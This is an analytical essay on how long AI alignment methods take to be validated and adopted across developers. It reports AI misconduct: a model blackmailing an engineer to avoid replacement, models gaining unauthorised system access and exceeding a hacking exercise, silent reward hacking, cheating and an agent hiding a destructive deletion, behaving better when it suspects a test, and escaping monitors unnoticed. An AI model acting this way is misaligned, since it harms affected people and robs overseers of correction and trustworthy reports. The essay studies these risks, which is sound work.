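If searching directly on the target made the difference, developers may be able to avoid much of the difficulty of transfer. A 60-hour search would add little to the adoption lag, even if developers had to repeat it for every new model. But the search can't begin until a suitable checkpoint exists, so developers can't finish this part of the work years in advance.

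### A safety rule that Google broke by accident

A developer can fail to apply a known method correctly. Google has a rule against penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering. Those notes can reveal that a model is cheating. If training punishes the model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

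*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

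If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 by the end. The number of silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the model's written reasoning could have concluded that hacking had fallen.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that pressure on the written reasoning caused the change.

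The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, but it shows that a developer can know a rule, understand the reason for it and still break it. Yudkowsky's argument that some safety properties have to hold everywhere in a system seems to apply. A company may train a model on many tasks with different scoring systems, and one incorrectly connected score could break the rule.

Developers therefore need time both to build a method and to check that they have applied it correctly. The checks matter especially when a mistake can hide the evidence that would normally reveal it. One accident can't show how often this happens, or how much time the checks would add to the lag.

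### From finding a fault to correcting it

Anthropic's blackmail tests give a rough date range for one correction. In May 2025, Anthropic published the system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 learned that a company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

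Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Blockchain News reports that Haiku 4.5 and later models achieved near-perfect scores on automated assessments of behaviour such as blackmail and sabotage. About five months therefore passed between the report of the fault and the release of a model that largely avoided it. Haiku models are smaller than Opus models, and Opus 4.5 followed in November, six months after Opus 4.

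These five or six months include the wait for the next release and any time Anthropic spent looking for a remedy, so the engineering itself may have been much quicker. The result also depends on the automated assessments being reliable.

According to Blockchain News, the improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. The August experiment lacked this kind of evidence. The result shows that an alignment improvement can survive further training, but not that the fix for the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint would have, because it concerns different training and a narrower set of behaviours.

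Other faults have lasted longer. Anthropic partly corrected cheating on coding tasks before it released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, yet the problem persisted in Opus 4.5 nine months later. Anthropic may have fixed the blackmail behaviour unusually quickly because it had a clear example and could test for it repeatedly.

A developer also has to notice a fault before it can start correcting it. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed three incidents on July 30. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

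Sometimes the necessary test doesn't exist when a developer releases a model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for measuring it came later.

The January incident went unidentified for about seven months. If correcting the underlying fault then took as long as correcting the blackmail behavior did, a corrected model would come out about a year after the incident.

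## Testing whether a solution works before release

Anthropic could repeat its blackmail scenario with each new model. Developers most need to know what a system will do when it is more capable than any tested so far and has a real chance to escape human control. They cannot test this the same way, because giving the system that chance would create the danger they want to rule out.

Testers have already faced this problem with lesser dangers. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access left on so that the model had the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.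 The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its evaluation work about two months after disclosing the incident. Tighter limits on internet access make such a test safer, but they can also help a model tell that the situation is artificial.

Evidence about one model also carries over imperfectly to the next, as the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed on a small scale. Validation may be the hardest stage to shorten. More engineers and chips can speed up much of the other technical work, but they can't provide observations of a system that doesn't exist yet or of a situation too dangerous to create.

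### Checking the result or trusting the process

Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. In an essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, for example by checking a proof or repeating an experiment. Process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced the work, for example by studying how an AI was trained and how it behaves on other tasks. Most real evaluations mix the two.

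Suppose an AI agent proposes a training method for keeping superhuman models honest. People can train existing models with it and measure how honest they become, but this doesn't test whether the method works on superhuman models. To judge that, they need either a theoretical argument they can follow or a good reason to trust the agent.

How well people can check the work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith considers checking easiest when the aim is to raise a number, as in much research on AI capabilities. Ordinary science is harder to check, but experiments can still contradict a hypothesis, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right, and their record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker. Applying test results to far more capable models probably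 relies at least partly on conceptual arguments. If AI speeds up measurable work the most, it could bring dangerous capabilities closer while validation stays slow.

When people can't check an AI's work, they can test it on many tasks with known answers and study whether its good conduct carries over to tasks without known answers. Carlsmith expects this to work very well unless the model is scheming, that is, secretly working against its overseers to gain power. A scheming model could do honest work where people can check it and sabotage the rest, or withhold its best research. Evaluators would then need much stronger evidence before relying on it.

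Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to detect scheming, and people could check those experiments as they check other science. That would speed up part of validation, but the hardest part would remain, which is inferring whether the results hold for models more capable than the ones tested.

### How long outside testing takes now

Developers usually give outside testers days or weeks to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects examples from system cards and evaluators' reports, including five of the examples below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) reported 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and three weeks later reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5.

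| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
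| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Developers start their own tests earlier. Anthropic, for example, tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training. Outside testers sometimes get early access too, but to an unfinished model. METR examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release on November 9.

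Testers spent much of this time on questions other than alignment. METR mainly measured what the models could do, and said it had not assessed the alignment of GPT-5 (METR) or Opus 5.5. SecureBio studied biological risks. UK AISI did use its three days with Opus 4.6 to look for misalignment, by testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught.

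Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. The model frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much without new experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model less than two weeks after Apollo first got access.

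These durations show how long developers have been willing to wait, but proper validation could take far longer. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

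Hurrying can weaken the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company thought this posed no significant risk with that model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers could miss dangerous capabilities for this reason.

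UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests of recent models, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also covers this result.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. But at a rate of 96%, only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of that suspicion. This leaves researchers with few runs for comparison, and those might involve unusual scenarios.

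A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

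A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Testing Fable 5.2 only with that line would have made it look far more honest than testing it only without. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

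Researchers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they're being tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of UK AISI's test interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the institute showed it a test and a real conversation, it picked out the test 80% of the time, while the earlier models did so 62% and 72% of the time. Researchers who counted only the mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

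Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from good results more than from bad ones, which makes validation harder because a developer needs good results before it can rely on a method.

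Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Anthropic has also tried repeating some of its audits while suppressing Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test. Such methods may recover some of the lost evidence, but researchers have to validate them too.

### Arguments that a system is safe enough

No single test can establish whether a solution works, so developers have begun to combine their evidence in safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

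Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 makes an argument of this kind. It claims that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals, that the company's alignment assessment found none, and that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. The last claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks, so Anthropic couldn't simply reuse the argument for a more capable model that was good at hiding its goals.

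Safety cases for frontier AI are still immature. Feakins and colleagues argue that most focus on the decision to deploy a finished model. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on design decisions made throughout its development, with tests as only one part. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

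*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about risk management more widely. Scientists have no stable consensus on many questions, and some new practices in AI conflict with established ones or may undermine them. In other cases, experts already agree on what to do, but organisations haven't done it properly. Developers could fix those failures before anyone solves alignment.

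Preparing a full safety case would take longer than two weeks of testing, but a developer could do much of the work alongside engineering. A developer that kept no record of its decisions during training would have to reconstruct them at the end, when delay is most expensive.

### Published evaluations of older models

Independent researchers could supply evidence developers lack the time or motive to collect, but they often study models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. It compared the models in each paper with the most capable one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

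The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those two models nine months apart, so the gap is very roughly a year of progress. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. The median gap was smaller in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, at 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace. Errors in the estimated dates may explain part of the difference. But researchers who report their test dates may also take more care to use recent models, in which case the smaller figure would understate the gap in the other papers.

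The audit covered fields such as medicine, law and education, so its figures may not apply to alignment research. A finding about an older model can also hold for newer ones, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests to check. For validation, though, even a four-month gap is a problem if the newer model is the first that can hide its behaviour.

### When to stop testing

Longer testing lowers the risk of relying on a false solution, but it uses up time before the capability date. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait too long.

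A solution that doesn't work can be worse than no solution if developers believe it works. They may build systems they otherwise wouldn't have built, and they may stop looking for a better method. If they all adopt the same flawed method, their systems could all fail in the same way.

An invented example shows how the two risks balance. Suppose a new method has an even chance of being sound. If it is flawed, tests expose the flaw after six months on average, with the same chance each month. Dangerous capability arrives at a rate of 0.10 a year, as in the earlier constant-rate example. A developer that discovers a flaw in time goes back to the search with a 40% chance of eventual success, and one that relies on a flawed method fails. Leaving out the other stages of the lag, the probability of success for a developer that plans to test for t years is

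0.5 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (2/2.1) × (1 − e^(−2.1t)).

The first term is the chance that the method is sound and passes its tests before dangerous capability arrives. The second term is the chance of finding a flaw in time and then succeeding with another method.

| Planned testing | Success if tests can expose every flaw | Success if half of flawed methods always pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
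| 2 weeks | 51% | 51% |
| 8 months | 61% | 54% |
| 12 months | 62% | 54% |
| 3 years | 56% | 47% |

Two weeks of testing barely helps in this example, and three years is too long. The best duration is about a year if tests can expose every flaw. A method that passes a year of such tests has an 88% chance of being sound.

The right-hand column shows the possible effect of evaluation awareness if half of flawed methods produce models that always behave well under test. A method that passes a year of testing then has only a 64% chance of being sound, and further testing cannot raise that above 67%. The best testing duration falls to about eight months, because extra time finds fewer flaws. Better tests would therefore help more than longer ones. If a year of testing exposed the hidden flaws as readily as the others, the probability of success would rise by about eight percentage points.

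The best length of testing also depends on how soon dangerous capability arrives. If it arrives after two years on average instead of ten, the best length falls to less than three months, even when tests can expose every flaw. A developer in that position might be right to stop testing early, but it would be relying on a method that still had a substantial chance of not working.

### Continuing to test after release

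Developers can argue that they don't need to finish validation before release, because they can give a new model to a few users, watch how it behaves and widen access as evidence accumulates. mtslive reports in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the US government, and that Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted partners. According to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, the government cleared GPT-5.6 and OpenAI released it to the public 13 days later, on July 9.

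Staged release can reveal failures too rare to appear in laboratory tests. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 investigations. If a model misbehaved once in a million conversations, an audit of that size would have about a 0.2% chance of including at least one case, while three million real conversations would have a 95% chance. Real use also contains fewer signs of a test that a model could detect. Staged release shortens the lag as well, because validation overlaps with adoption. These advantages strongly favor gradual release over another year of testing when a developer can notice and reverse the mistakes.

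The argument for staged release fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible, or if a misaligned model waits for a better opportunity. Such a model would behave well during a limited release, when it had few users and close supervision, just as an aligned model would. The early stages would then provide almost no evidence about the later ones.

Staged release depends on monitoring, which is becoming less reliable. UK AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required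 the most complex actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

Staged release can also come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. A company may give a new model access to its code and computers and use it for AI research months before any customer sees it. The model could be dangerous in that role, so the company needs evidence that the solution works before internal use begins, which a staged public release can't provide.

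## How alignment methods have spread between developers

After one developer has tested an alignment method and come to rely on it, other developers still have to adopt it. Developers often describe their training in papers and announcements, so methods already in use give some evidence of how long adoption takes. For two of these methods, the published record covers at least three developers.

| Method | First paper | First production use | Next documented developers |
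|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI, January 2021 | Meta, July 2023; Google, about December 2023 |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | Anthropic, about March 2023 | Google, about December 2023; DeepSeek, December 2024 |

The dates show when a developer released a model or described its methods. It may have started using a method earlier.

### Learning from human feedback

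Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Five thousand human judgements took about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company applied the method to GPT-3, its best language model at the time. People wrote example answers to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. It released an early version of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to customers in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default in January 2022.

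The first product came three years and seven months after the first paper, and most customers got it a year after that. The January 2021 date may be too early for the full method, because OpenAI notes that it trained the deployed models with a slightly different procedure from the one it described.

Most of this wait had little to do with adoption, because in 2017 no language model was good enough to be worth training this way. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and about seven months later OpenAI was offering customers a version trained with human help. The lag at the first developer was therefore 43 months counting from 2017, or seven counting from GPT-3's release. As the commenter on the planning post argued, a method discovered long before suitable models exist can't be deployed until they do.

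Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which it trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), 30 months after OpenAI released its first such model. Google followed with Gemini about five months later. Anthropic may have released an RLHF model before Meta and Google did. It had RLHF models to compare with its newer method by April 2023, but it is unclear when a public version of Claude first used RLHF.

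For most of those thirty months, Meta and Google had no comparable product in which to use the published method. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave them a reason to build one. From that point, Meta took about eight months to deploy the method and Google about a year.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements with a model's own. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and the model uses it to compare responses, for example by choosing the less harmful of two. Developers then train the model on the results.

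Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. It opened Claude to the public on March 14, 2023, after several months of closed testing with companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). In a later post about a new constitution, Anthropic says it first used the method on Claude in 2023 but doesn't name the version. If the March version used it, the method reached a public product three months after publication. That understates the time since discovery, because Anthropic's staff had been working on the idea before they published it.

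Google's version appears in *Gemini* (2023), which calls it "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Google used parts of its content policies as constitutions and had a language model revise answers and choose between candidates. For conversations about elections, for instance, the instructions encouraged the model not to take sides. (Google has revised the report since December 2023, so its description of the method may be somewhat later than that.)

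The Chinese developer DeepSeek was the third to adopt the method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning works well where software can check an answer, as in some maths and coding, but that nobody can write such a check for most other requests. For those requests, DeepSeek had its model vote on the quality of answers under constitutional principles and used the votes as the reward. Google adopted the method about nine months after Claude's launch, and DeepSeek did so after about 21 months.

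Although the three companies adopted the same technique, they did not adopt a common set of goals. DeepSeek cited a large improvement in subjective evaluations as evidence that the technique worked, and its report presents the approach as a route to self-improving models. The same procedure can train a model on good principles, bad ones or ones unrelated to safety. If a future alignment solution depends on both a procedure and the right goals, a developer could adopt the procedure and still train a misaligned model.

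### Reasoning about rules, and filters

Two other methods are in wide use, but it is harder to trace who got them from whom.

The first method trains a model to reason about safety rules. *Gemini* reports that Google turned to it because new kinds of harmful request keep appearing, and quick fixes often don't generalise to similar requests. Google found it worthwhile to train models to reason step by step from its safety policies, so that they would work with the concepts behind the rules instead of particular examples of harm. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier constitution listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons for them, in the hope that Claude will apply them sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Claude also uses the document to write training data for later models. OpenAI calls its version of the method deliberative alignment.

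Several companies may have developed this idea partly on their own. Independent invention shortens the adoption lag just as copying does, but it makes past adoption times a poor guide to how quickly companies copy each other.

Filters are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI offered filters for unsafe outputs by January 2022, and Google made safety filters the default for business customers of its Gemini models. The idea has no obvious first paper, since websites screened users' posts long before chatbots existed.

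A filter sits outside the model, so a developer can add one after training and update it at any time. This makes filters about the easiest safety measure to adopt, but they don't change the model itself. A filter might recognise instructions for making a weapon but miss an agent that quietly underperforms on safety research, because nothing in the agent's output may look forbidden.

### Why some methods spread quickly

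RLHF spread because it made a better product, so even a company that cared nothing about alignment would have wanted it. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The RLHF training took less than 2% of the computing power and data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

At first, training only on customers' tasks made the models worse at some academic language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to adopt methods with this effect. Its researchers reduced the loss by mixing a little of GPT-3's original training data into the new training. Developers had even more reason to adopt Constitutional AI. In comparisons published by Anthropic (2023), people rated the resulting models more helpful and less harmful than models trained with ordinary RLHF.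 The new models gave fewer evasive answers and often explained their refusals.

Few proposed methods do that well. The agents' fixes for ten alignment failures, for example, all came with lower instruction-following scores.

Publication has also helped methods spread. Google and DeepSeek both cite Anthropic's paper, and Anthropic has released its new constitution under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. OpenAI was slower to publish its full method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* came out in March 2022, 14 months after the first version reached customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that a race gives developers a reason to keep important research ideas secret from competitors. Developers would have the most reason to hide methods that improve the product, which competitors would also adopt most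 readily.

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. Inquirer Technology's *Anthropic AI Launches Claude To Rival ChatGPT* (2023) notes that Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, and a third co-author, Leike, joined the company later. Two more co-authors, Shane Legg and Miljan Martic, worked at DeepMind, which Google already owned. Google therefore had people who knew the method from the beginning, but its first documented production use came more than six years later, once it had a product that needed the method.

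A new method also spreads faster if it fits the training process a developer already has. By 2023, large developers had a way to train models on preferences, and Constitutional AI mostly changed where the preferences came from. That may partly explain why it reached a second developer in about nine months. A method that is cheap to run could still be hard to adopt if it meant rewriting the training software or hiring people with skills the company lacked.

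Even when a method fits well, a developer may have to keep adapting it after adopting it. Google found that safety training on text didn't work for requests that combined text with images, so it had to create new training data for them. It also brought in local experts for different languages, since hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States. A company could truthfully report using a method that it had largely not applied to its newest type of model.

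### What the record leaves out

All of these methods were successes. OpenAI's 2022 announcement mentions several other approaches that researchers were exploring at the time, such as filtering the original training data, adding control tokens and steering a model's output during generation. A fair estimate of adoption time would have to track every method from that period and count the unused ones as not yet adopted.

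Measuring the lag only among methods that developers adopted could greatly understate it. Suppose researchers publish ten methods, and developers adopt two of them after a year and never adopt the other eight. The average lag among the adopted methods is one year, but a new method has only a 20% chance of reaching a product in that time.

The record also covers only the first two or three developers to adopt a method after its originator. It doesn't show when the last relevant developer adopted the method, and that date determines the length of the lag.

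Older methods also solved easier problems. People could read a chatbot's answers and say which they preferred, so developers could see improvement within days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers expect most current techniques, including RLHF, to work only up to a certain level of capability. A method for systems beyond that level might make no visible difference to customers, because its main benefit would be preventing a rare disaster. Companies would then lack the strongest motive they had for adopting RLHF.

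If a public method costs little and improves the product, a reasonable starting estimate is that the next two developers will adopt it nine to 21 months after the first, though this estimate is based on one method. This section has no example of an expensive method that customers wouldn't notice.

### How uneven developers remain

Companies also differ greatly in what they promise to do about dangerous models. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

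A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is 36 points above the median. The gap comes from practices that at least one developer has committed to more fully than the typical developer has, so closing it requires no scientific discovery. It is widest in risk governance (which includes audits and who makes decisions), where the best combination would score 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance is also where developers could borrow most from other industries, so not knowing what to do is a poor explanation for the low scores.

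The frameworks mostly describe research directions for preventing loss of control of AI instead of safeguards against it, so adopting each other's best practices wouldn't help companies much in this area. Some companies have also weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, so a practice can weaken after it has spread. Several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to what competitors have released, which could let them lower their standards if one competitor does.

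The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Tests of the models themselves show even larger differences. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами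 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The other figures come from Gray Swan.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

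Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a spread of about 55 percentage points, even though its staff presumably know the same things whichever model they are working on. The models belong to different generations and product lines, and differences in their training could matter more than which company made them. The seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI has a method against cheating that Google hasn't adopted yet.

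Results also depend on the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the UK institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to when told that its task was a benchmark.

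A cheating rate doesn't show when a lag began, and nobody outside these companies knows which methods produced the rates in the table.

Repeated testing could give a better measure of the lag between developers. If Gray Swan keeps testing new releases the same way, researchers could record when each developer's best model first falls below a threshold such as 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached that level by mid-November 2026, but none of the three Google models in the table had. The time until Google reaches it would measure how far behind its results are, though Google might get there with its own method.

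### Does every developer have to adopt the method?

The history of RLHF and Constitutional AI supports an optimistic view of adoption. On this view, researchers who find a good, cheap method can demonstrate it on current models, publish it and help companies implement it. Employees, customers and campaigners can then ask for that specific method, and a company that wants to look responsible can easily do so by adopting it. If the method is cheap enough, most large developers would probably adopt it without much argument.

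Others doubt that a good method would be enough. A forum post, *What if we solve AI Safety but no one cares*, lists four reasons why companies might ignore a solution even if leading safety researchers had endorsed it:

- They think dangerous AI is still far off, so the method doesn't apply to what they are building.
- They find the ideas hard to understand, and apply them wrongly or not at all.
- They would make less money or fall behind competitors.
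- They want to try something new and don't believe the warnings.

The post gives no evidence for these, but some exists elsewhere. For example, Google applied a method wrongly when it accidentally penalized its model's reasoning. The worry about money didn't stop developers from adopting RLHF, which paid for itself, but it would apply fully to a method that made a model slower or less capable.

These obstacles need different remedies. If a company doesn't care about a cheap method, pressure from its staff or the public may be enough. If the method is inconvenient, engineers can make it easier to use. But if an aligned model can't compete with an unaligned one, persuasion will probably fail, and adoption may depend on a law that applies to every competitor.

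The danger from a developer that doesn't adopt an alignment method depends on whether the more careful developers can limit the harm its system does. Suppose an aligned system takes 10% more effort to build, and each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of making that effort. The chance that all five do so is 59%. If a single unaligned system can cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop, there is a 41% chance that at least one dangerous system gets built, even though the method adds only 10% to the effort.

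A developer that doesn't adopt the alignment solution is less of a threat if other developers' aligned systems can contain its unaligned one. Aligned systems could find and repair security holes before an unaligned system exploits them, help governments detect dangerous projects and speed up alignment research. An unaligned system would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies if many aligned systems were equally capable. In that case, it might be enough for the leader and a few others to adopt the solution. The leader would still face a dilemma before deploying an aligned system, because rushing could cause a catastrophe and waiting could let a less careful developer go first.

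Success therefore depends on the alignment method, how developers decide what to release, and whether they can coordinate. Strength in one area can make up for some weakness in another. A free method that works on every model would need little coordination, and developers that trusted each other to wait could manage for years without a method. Moderate success in all three areas is riskier. For example, a careful company with a nearly finished solution might launch early because of a false report that a competitor was about to launch.

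Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that adoption of an alignment method by the leading developer would be enough. AI may improve in steps too small to give the first developer to take one a decisive advantage over the rest. A developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect the leader's adoption to be enough often assume that some step will bring a decisive advantage. Followers can stay close by training on the leader's outputs or by stealing its model. AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level would keep out the most capable state attackers. If followers stay close, their systems become dangerous soon after the leader's do, so each follower needs the method almost as urgently.

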